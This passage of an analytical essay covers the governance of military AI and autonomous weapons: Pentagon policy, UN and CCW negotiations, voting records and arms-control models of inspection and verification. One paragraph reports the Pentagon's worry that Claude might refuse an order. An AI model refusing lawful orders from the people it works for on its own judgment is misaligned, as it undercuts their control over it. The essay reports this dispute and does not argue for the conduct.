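| December 2024 | Congress requires regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons | Tightened | Oversight of the Pentagon |
| January 2026 | The Pentagon demands "any lawful use" | Loosened | Speed, and government authority over suppliers |
| April 2026 | New US targeting doctrine foresees AI that initiates actions | Loosening foreseen | The speed of war and adversaries' AI |
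| June 2026 | Trump orders faster adoption of AI and a new policy on weapons autonomy | Not yet clear | Faster adoption |
| September 2026 | The Pentagon requires human review of AI-written changes to safety-critical code | Tightened | Security and accountability |

Only the targeting doctrine clearly cites a rival's conduct. The Pentagon approved it without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor it. According to the doctrine, the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Robert Work described a similar pressure in 2016.

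But the passage comes from a chapter about the future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and contains new material on reducing harm to civilians. The military's Joint Staff said the revision came from a process of several years that drew on exercises and wargames. A Pentagon official said that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

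The policy that Trump ordered in June would be a better test, because it could change what the armed forces may do. He directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon had 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in early September, and no new version appears to be public. Congress may push the other way. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

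The dispute with Anthropic doesn't fit the escalation loop well. Neither Trump's order nor Hegseth's mentions a foreign rival, and both present the issue as a company trying to dictate to the government. Rivalry may still have contributed indirectly, since people who fear moving too slowly usually fear that someone else might move faster. When Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he gave a different reason for speed, citing cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In Richardson's model, that is closer to a constant push to arm than to a reaction to the other side.

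In February 2025, Google cited competition more openly when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Its executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

Public evidence does not show that China or Russia loosened their rules in response to the United States. China set out its narrow definition of autonomous weapons in 2018, so it cannot have been responding to American changes in 2026. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. Neither has published anything as demanding as Directive 3000.09, yet the Pentagon has kept the directive's central requirement for more than a decade, including through the 2023 revision. This is evidence against the idea that a rival's looser rules quickly weaken a country's own.

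This evidence comes disproportionately from the United States, which publishes enough versions of its rules to compare and where journalists can obtain some unpublished ones. China's armed forces could have loosened their operating rules twice since 2023 without outsiders knowing. Stated reasons are also unreliable, because an official who wants fewer restrictions for domestic reasons may mention China to persuade Congress. So far the record supports only half of the feedback loop, in that one state has begun to plan for looser rules partly because of what it expects from its rivals.

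### The case for national rules

Defenders of national rules argue that states already have good reasons to restrain themselves. The law of war applies to every weapon, however its targets are chosen. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties, including Britain, China and Russia, to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

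National rules also have practical advantages over treaties. An armed force can punish an officer who disobeys them, a government can revise them as technology changes, and they can be far more specific than any treaty rivals would sign.

The law of war is weakest where it relies on a state to judge itself, as the United States did after Minab. Weapons reviews have a similar weakness because Article 36 does not require a government to publish the result or even to tell other states that it held a review. A review can also become outdated when engineers change the software. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes, but a foreign government cannot confirm that they took place.

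Military self-interest is the most convincing argument in defence of national rules. Commanders do not want weapons that attack their own side, as Patriot missiles did in Iraq. In September 2026 the Pentagon required human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The requirement was in a document meant to speed up software delivery, and no treaty demanded it.

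But self-interest protects the weapon's owner first. Both sides in the Anthropic dispute appealed to reliability but drew opposite conclusions. Anthropic thought that Claude made too many mistakes to run a lethal weapon alone. The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse an order. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Katsas as saying at the hearing in May that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Testing can make a weapon more likely to do what its owner intends. That should reduce accidents, including some that might start a crisis, but it gives the owner's enemy no assurance about those intentions.

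## International negotiations from 2014 to 2026

National rules leave each government guessing about its rivals. Since 2014, diplomats have discussed shared rules, mostly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention restricts incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons through separate protocols, and a member state doesn't have to join every protocol. Russia or the United States could therefore let others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and stay out of it. Both have still resisted one, perhaps because other states could judge them by its standard.

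### The CCW talks up to September 2026

In 2013 the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The first took place in 2014. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that the review conference of December 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, which affirm that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The 2021 review conference failed to agree on steps towards new law, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority that included the United States and Russia of holding the majority hostage.

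In November 2023, the experts received a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats could now draft definitions and rules without first agreeing whether the result would be legally binding. Progress was still slow, both in the expert group and at the parties' annual meeting. The November 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

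The experts finished their report in September 2026. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the report. The final text no longer refers to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct why a weapon attacked. The secure records that Altmann and Sauer proposed for investigating suspicious attacks would depend on it, so the cuts removed a possible starting point for verification.

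### How consensus works

A decision in the CCW passes only if none of its 128 parties objects. If each party had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, all 128 would accept it only 28% of the time. In practice their decisions aren't independent, and many governments will drop an objection to avoid standing alone. But on the first day of the November 2026 conference, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

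There is a serious case for the consensus rule, because states that don't own a weapon can easily vote to ban it, and a ban without the owners would leave the most dangerous arsenals as they were. Consensus gives the owners a reason to keep attending, but it also makes agreements rare. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* relays a Guardian report that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly too harsh, because the parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

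A majority of the parties can get around part of the consensus rule by using Article 8 of the convention to call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate, and by September there were 70, or 55% of the parties. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A single state could therefore still block the protocol when it came up for adoption.

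### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument and wanted to complete them within a year. Separately, 50 states supported a call for a strict negotiating mandate. The sponsors of that call, led by Ireland, suggested 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines.

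The fullest account of the bargaining comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. By his account, a clear majority began the week behind a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The plan then shrank:

1. On Thursday evening, brackets marked all its operative parts as disputed.
2. On Friday afternoon it became a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
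3. During the night it became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 it was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared going home with nothing (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

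The experts now have until 2028 to produce the instrument. They may also recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Løvold replies, in effect, that Russia and the United States each kept a veto over it. Both are right, and the veto applies twice, because the experts must agree on the text and the parties must then agree to make it law.

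### Who resisted binding rules, and on what grounds

The table combines diplomats' accounts to several news organisations with what governments said themselves.

| Government | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Refused to negotiate |
| United States | Non-binding guidelines, after five years of talks |
| Israel | Opposed binding rules |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Resisted binding rules |
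| France | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| China, Iran, Ukraine | Supported or were open to a new protocol |
| The seven sponsors | A binding instrument within a year |

France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict mandate, so either they changed position or they wanted firm deadlines for a partly voluntary document. China's openness may not mean much, because it defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a ban based on its definition would require it to give up almost nothing. A French researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* called China's stance "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Ukraine's support is more surprising, since the country depends on drones to survive. It counts somewhat against the idea that a threatened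 state always rejects limits, although Ukraine could be confident that Russia would block them.

The main objection to a treaty is that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, so each state should apply it through its own controls. The US government largely takes this view. Some American conservatives also worry about sovereignty. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute warns in Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow* that international dictates can have lasting unintended consequences.

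Another objection is that law restrains only those who obey it. In a recent speech that was not about autonomous weapons, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords". The repeated prisoner's dilemma supports his point when cheating can't be detected. But a government worried mainly about cheating should want weapons that record their decisions, and in September the American delegation helped weaken the text that mentioned traceability. A wish to avoid restrictions explains this better than fear of cheating does.

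### What the General Assembly votes show

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
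| 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) and the 2025 figures from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 vote was in the Assembly's disarmament committee, whose drafts go to the full Assembly later, so it is best compared with the committee's 2023 vote of 164 to 5. That comparison shows no growth in support over three years.

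However, the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2023 text stressed the urgent need to address the problem. In 2025 the Assembly asked CCW parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for negotiations outright. Nearly all the supporters have continued to vote in favour, but the United States, which did so in 2023 and 2024, then switched to voting against.

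Support also shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. While 163 states voted for the resolution, around 100 wanted binding rules within a fairly short time, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Human Rights Watch counted 76 that were ready to negotiate in the CCW. Fifty joined the October call, and seven sponsored the proposal. These lists come from different occasions, and some states that vote in the Assembly are not CCW parties. Still, voting for a non-binding resolution commits a government to little, so 163 is a poor estimate of how many would sign a strict treaty.

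The United States and Russia voted against the 2026 text, and China abstained. These three countries, the largest military spenders, accounted for about 54% of the world's military spending in 2024, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A treaty among the other states could still discourage exports and make certain attacks more embarrassing, but it would not limit a cycle in which Washington, Beijing and Moscow arm in response to each other.

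The Assembly has also started separate talks on military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Its 2025 resolution on that subject only arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva, but the United States and Russia again voted against it, and it passed by 167 votes to 5. Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that many participants in those exchanges warned that faster decisions raise the risk of unintended escalation.

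### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

Governments that find UN talks too slow can endorse voluntary principles instead. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Each summit ends with a nonbinding document that attending governments may endorse.

| Summit | Endorsements at the time | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
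| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of these documents. Reuters reported that 85 countries attended in 2026 and fewer than half endorsed the resulting document. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. Brekelmans, whose government wanted the limits, was describing the expectation behind the rule-weakening loop. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which would have reduced endorsements even if no government feared a rival's weapons.

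The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit. It calls on states to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly and be able to deactivate any system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures resemble those in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

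Many of the endorsers are American allies, so the declaration mostly coordinates armed forces that would not fight each other. It could still reduce accidents. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, better testing lowers the chance that a state's forces attack by mistake, which also helps its rival. The rival would have to trust that the testing was done, because the declaration does not provide for inspections.

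### Human control over nuclear use

The major powers agree most about human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that people would control all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over that decision. A month later the annual US defence act made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some statement in favour of human control, although the wording varies.

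Biden and Xi's statement mentions only the decision itself. A president could keep to it while giving the order after software had classified a radar track as a missile, estimated how many more were coming and recommended a response. The 2022 promise also covers actions that inform the decision, which is where both Payne and Jensen et al. expect language models to have influence. The first draft of the Political Declaration contained almost the same promise, but the United States removed it from the final version in November 2023.

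Agreement on the principle did not lead to agreement on a resolution. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of them had made the 2022 promise, so they probably did not object to human control as such. They may have objected to the text's description of it as an interim step before the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals.

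Outsiders can check very little of this. Anyone can read the American statute and notice if Congress repeals it, and members of Congress can question officials in secret. But neither Washington nor Beijing can examine the other's launch software or see who or what advises the person in command. Even a full description of a system might not settle whether it is consistent with the promise. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter, built in the 1980s, that used sensors to detect a nuclear attack. They said a small crew in a bunker could then retaliate if the leadership was dead. Humans make the final decision in such a system, but almost all their information comes from the machine.

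The promise may hold without inspection because few leaders want to hand the most important decision of their lives to a program. The main temptation to automate is that it could make nuclear threats more believable, as it did in the British surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz. The agreement is useful, but it is weak evidence that rivals would accept a limit on weapons they want to build.

### The US–China channel

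Biden and Xi reached their understanding at a bilateral meeting rather than in a UN forum. After Donald Trump and Xi held their own summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement used a plainer name for the dialogue, "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

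Little has visibly come of it so far. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Guardian, the American delegation said in Geneva in November that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met at the Asia-Pacific summit. This is only one side's account, and the same delegation declined to support a binding treaty.

An incident channel is a confidence-building measure. If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship without orders, Washington could use the channel to say that the drone had malfunctioned and that similar drones were grounded. The message would arrive too late to stop an exchange between machines that lasted only seconds, but it might prevent a retaliatory strike the next day. The telephone line between India's and Pakistan's armies served a similar purpose in May 2025.

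A call only helps, though, if the other government answers it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The other government also has to believe the caller, who could falsely claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. Data from the weapon would make the claim more credible, which is another reason the loss of traceability from the CCW text matters.

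### One forum or many

A diplomat who followed military AI in 2026 had to attend a REAIM summit in February, CCW sessions in March and from late August, the informal exchanges in Geneva, the Assembly's committee in October and the review conference in November. Large foreign ministries can staff all of these meetings, but many small ones cannot. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp identify this problem as one disadvantage of fragmentation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), which draws on the history of other international regimes.

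Cihon, Maas and Kemp argue that a central body would have more political weight, cost less to take part in, and make it harder for states to take an issue to whichever forum suits them. But central bodies are slow to create and hard to change, and powerful members may capture them. Strict rules also drive states away, so rules that every state accepts tend to be weak. They conclude that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmented governance.

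The CCW talks fit the case against centralisation fairly well. The CCW was close to the only intergovernmental forum for autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2022, and it produced eleven non-binding principles in that time. It adopted a stronger mandate in 2023, about two weeks after the first vote in the General Assembly's committee. The timing suggests that competition from another forum helped, although the CCW's own schedule required a decision that month. Meetings outside the CCW also kept discussion going. More than 900 people from over 140 countries attended a conference in Vienna in April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons*, and no state could veto what they discussed.

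Research on overlapping institutions is divided. Robert Keohane and David Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), argue that loosely linked institutions can adapt more easily than a single comprehensive one. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), argue that fragmentation favours powerful states, which can abandon a forum or create a new one when they dislike the rules. The American record partly supports both arguments. The United States wrote the Political Declaration to suit its own preferences, and its allies could endorse it while treaty talks stalled. But treaty supporters also switched forums, going to the General Assembly because Russia could not block them there.

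Keohane and Victor also argue that there are so many institutions because states with different interests rarely agree to build a single one. On that view, talks on military AI are scattered because states disagree. The events of 2025 and 2026 support this reading. The United States opposed three General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2025, declined to endorse the REAIM document in February 2026 and resisted a binding mandate in November. Its position was much the same in every forum, so the number of forums probably does not explain it. The American vote changed in the same year as the presidency, while the main forums stayed as they were.

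Holding talks in many forums may still do a little harm. Russia has long argued that the CCW is the right place for this subject and that parallel talks undermine it, so the General Assembly's resolutions give Russia another argument for delay. But moving all the talks into the CCW would leave every party with its veto, while moving them to a body that votes by majority would probably produce a treaty that neither the United States nor Russia would join.

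Rivalry does not fully explain the failure either. The United States and Russia were on opposite sides for most of the war in Ukraine, yet in September 2026 both delegations pressed for a weaker text. RBC-Ukraine reports that the two spent about 15 hours on changes and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Each may want to avoid that requirement because it fears the other, or China. Or each may find the weapons useful against any opponent, in which case reassurance about a rival's intentions would not bring either closer to a treaty.

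## Past arms agreements between rivals

The deadlock in Geneva was not unusual for arms control. In *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. Her count includes limits that winners imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states on fairly good terms. Agreements that rivals entered freely are therefore even rarer.

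Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race can leave both sides paying for weapons that cancel each other out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating only partly explains this, since a state that wants to prove its good faith can let inspectors in. The problem, they argue, is that inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things.

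### A model of inspection and exposure

Their model has two states. B can try to arm in secret, and A wants to prevent it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Without a deal, B tries to arm, and A either puts up with this or responds by attacking or building weapons of its own.
2. In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it better terms in whatever they are quarrelling about. Both gain, because they avoid the cost of weapons or war.
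3. B will comply only if A is likely enough to catch it cheating. Sometimes A's satellites and spies are good enough for that.
4. If they are not, B can admit inspectors. But the inspectors may also learn where B's forces are weak, so A would do better in a war.
5. If A would gain too much from attacking, no deal can satisfy both states.

Suppose lasting peace is worth 100 in total, which A and B divide. Without a deal, they end up in a conflict. A expects 55 from it, B expects 30, and the other 15 is wasted. If B managed to arm, it could expect 80. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 1.8 and succeeds 20% of the time, and a payoff one period later is worth 0.9 of the same payoff today.

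B's temptation to cheat is then 0.9 × 0.2 × (80 − 30) − 1.8 = 7.2. The most that A can offer B for complying is the 15 that they save by avoiding conflict. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because new weapons are impossible to hide in the model, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. If τ is A's chance of detecting a failed attempt, B complies when

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 15 ≥ 7.2, or τ ≥ 42%.

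Suppose A's satellites and spies would detect only 30% of failed attempts, so a deal requires inspectors. B can always expel them and try to arm, which is worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 − 1.8/0.9 = 38 to B. That leaves at most 62 for A. If the inspectors reveal so much that A could expect more than 62 from a conflict, A would rather attack than keep the deal.

The table shows how the range of workable inspections changes if each extra percentage point of detection also improves A's outcome in a conflict at B's expense.

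| A's gain in a conflict per extra point of detection | Lowest detection rate that deters B | Highest detection rate that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 44% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 47.5% | 65% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 65% | 47.5% | No |

The lowest useful rate rises down the table because A demands more as an attack becomes more attractive, leaving less to reward B. No level of inspection works above a gain of 0.3 per point.

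In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether state B was arming, however tempting it was to cheat. They also show that a state may refuse inspectors even when it has no secret programme to hide. When there is no deal in the model, everyone knows that B is arming, but B still keeps inspectors out to protect its chances in a conflict. Slow detection makes cooperation harder both in this model and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in this model faster detection can also reduce B's chances in a conflict.

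### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm this from outside, and had learned of most of Iraq's earlier biological programme only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore wanted to search Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also guarded him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspections, and senior American officials took this as evidence that he had weapons.

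Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspections and that the 2003 war would not have happened. They are probably too confident about the war, because the US government was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have invaded even after a clean report. The evidence that he feared the inspectors were spies is stronger, since it includes recordings of his meetings with senior officials.

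Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for almost the opposite reason, because it had too few weapons. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Inspections could have exposed what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France, which relied on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany, might have stopped believing that promise. France insisted on inspections for any limit on armies or air forces, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. The two countries never agreed on such a limit. The powers did limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could easily see them.

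Two similar Cold War negotiations had different results. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 because Washington wanted inspections that Moscow refused. In 1972 the two governments limited long-range missiles in the SALT I agreement without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, but by the end of the decade it was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed above ground. The two changes overlapped, so it is hard to say which made the agreement possible.

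Lorries carried the shorter-range missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and could move them at night, so silos were no help in monitoring them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this itself, because Soviet inspectors could have entered plants with secret stealth and radar technology. The treaty became possible when negotiators found a much narrower arrangement that revealed less. Inspectors watched one missile factory in each country, and a sensor at the Soviet one could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

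Arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Better inspections might not have saved all of this money, since governments also had other reasons to arm.

### Drones, software and computing centres

Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, so Vaynman and Volpe ask which kinds of overlap make arms agreements difficult. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian versions look alike. That access is more dangerous when the technology is widely used, because it exposes more unrelated secrets.

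| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections of a narrow set of sites | Cyber weapons, modern drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

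Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies. They call one category the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons show how such negotiations fail. In 1978 Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The United States refused, and later said that the inspections needed to settle such questions would reveal too much. The evidence that agreements are rare in the dead zone is persuasive, but the same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and some agreements may have failed because governments wanted the weapons.

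Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006, when cheap commercial models began to spread. Small FPV drones belong there because they share motors and cameras with hobby aircraft. A Shahed is probably easier to distinguish, because an aircraft built to carry explosives hundreds of kilometres has little civilian use. A limit on long-range attack drones therefore looks more practical than a limit on all military drones, though inspectors in the factories would still see other weapons.

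Military software is harder to limit than either kind of drone. Vaynman and Volpe expect that the signs of military use would be buried in source code, and that governments would refuse to share the code because it could reveal how other weapons work.

The study does not classify the large computing centres that train and run AI models, because it excludes the means of producing weapons. By its measures, these centres seem to be a mixed case. The biggest are expensive, few in number and easy to see from above, like nuclear plants, so a rival could count them without inspectors. But a centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a chatbot or a targeting system, and inspecting its computers could expose the secrets of many companies. Checking what the centres do therefore falls into the dead zone, unless new verification methods can confirm the type of work without revealing its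 content.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour when they cannot limit technology. A rule against flying drones within a certain distance of a rival's warships, for example, can be verified without access to factories or code. But a violation can be seen only once it has happened, which may be too late if the drone is attacking.

### How political change opens and closes chances

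Technology does not fully explain why rivals who refuse an agreement for years suddenly accept one. Vaynman's explanation is political upheaval at home, such as a new leader, a changed cabinet or public unrest. It makes rivals less sure what the government will do next, and she argues that this uncertainty makes agreements more likely. There are two ways this can happen:

- Hedging: states that used to trust each other's informal restraint begin to have doubts, so they write it down and add light checks, such as exchanging reports.
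- Risking: states that expected each other to cheat begin to think that cooperation might work, so they try it with strict inspections.

The second way is more relevant to Washington, Beijing and Moscow. Suppose a government gains 10 from an agreement if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 15 without inspections, but only 3 with them because it finds out early. Inspections cost 2 whether or not the rival complies. If the government sees a 10% chance of compliance, it expects to lose from the agreement with or without inspections. At 50%, the agreement is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 − 2 = 1.5 with inspections and −2.5 without them. The government still doesn't trust its rival, but it now has a reason to try an agreement with inspections.

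The INF Treaty fits this account. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers studied Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections. In September 1987, American officials argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The two countries signed the treaty that December.

By the same logic, the chance for an agreement ends when a government becomes confident again that its rival will cheat. Political change can also bring to power leaders who reject limits altogether. Coe and Vaynman say that changes in German and Japanese politics led those countries to abandon the interwar naval treaties. Vaynman's claim is about the average effect of political upheaval, which cannot be very large because governments change far more often than rivals sign agreements. In November 2026, less than three weeks after the president's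 party had lost Congress, the American delegation in Geneva still resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Six precedents

| Agreement | What it covered | How the parties checked | What it achieved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic weapons and the means of making them | An international authority would have run or inspected nuclear facilities | Nothing | Moscow rejected it |
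| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and public reports | A pause in the battleship race | Japan gave notice, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous behaviour by American and Soviet ships and aircraft | Each navy watched the other, and they met every year | Fewer dangerous encounters | It outlasted the Soviet Union |
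| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections for 13 years, then satellites | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | A permanent international inspectorate | Members destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared | Still in force, despite violations |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | Members' own reports and private monitors | Members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines | Still in force, but five European members have left |

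The Baruch Plan was the only one of the six that would have created an authority able to overrule the rivals. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and that no state be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Either order would have left one of the two countries exposed for a time. The goal of zero weapons made this worse because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, a few hidden bombs matter far more if nobody else has any than if everyone has a hundred.

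The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had modest aims and worked for more than a decade. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy scrapped some ships and cancelled others, but competition shifted to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. A treaty that limited drone airframes but not software could likewise shift competition to software.

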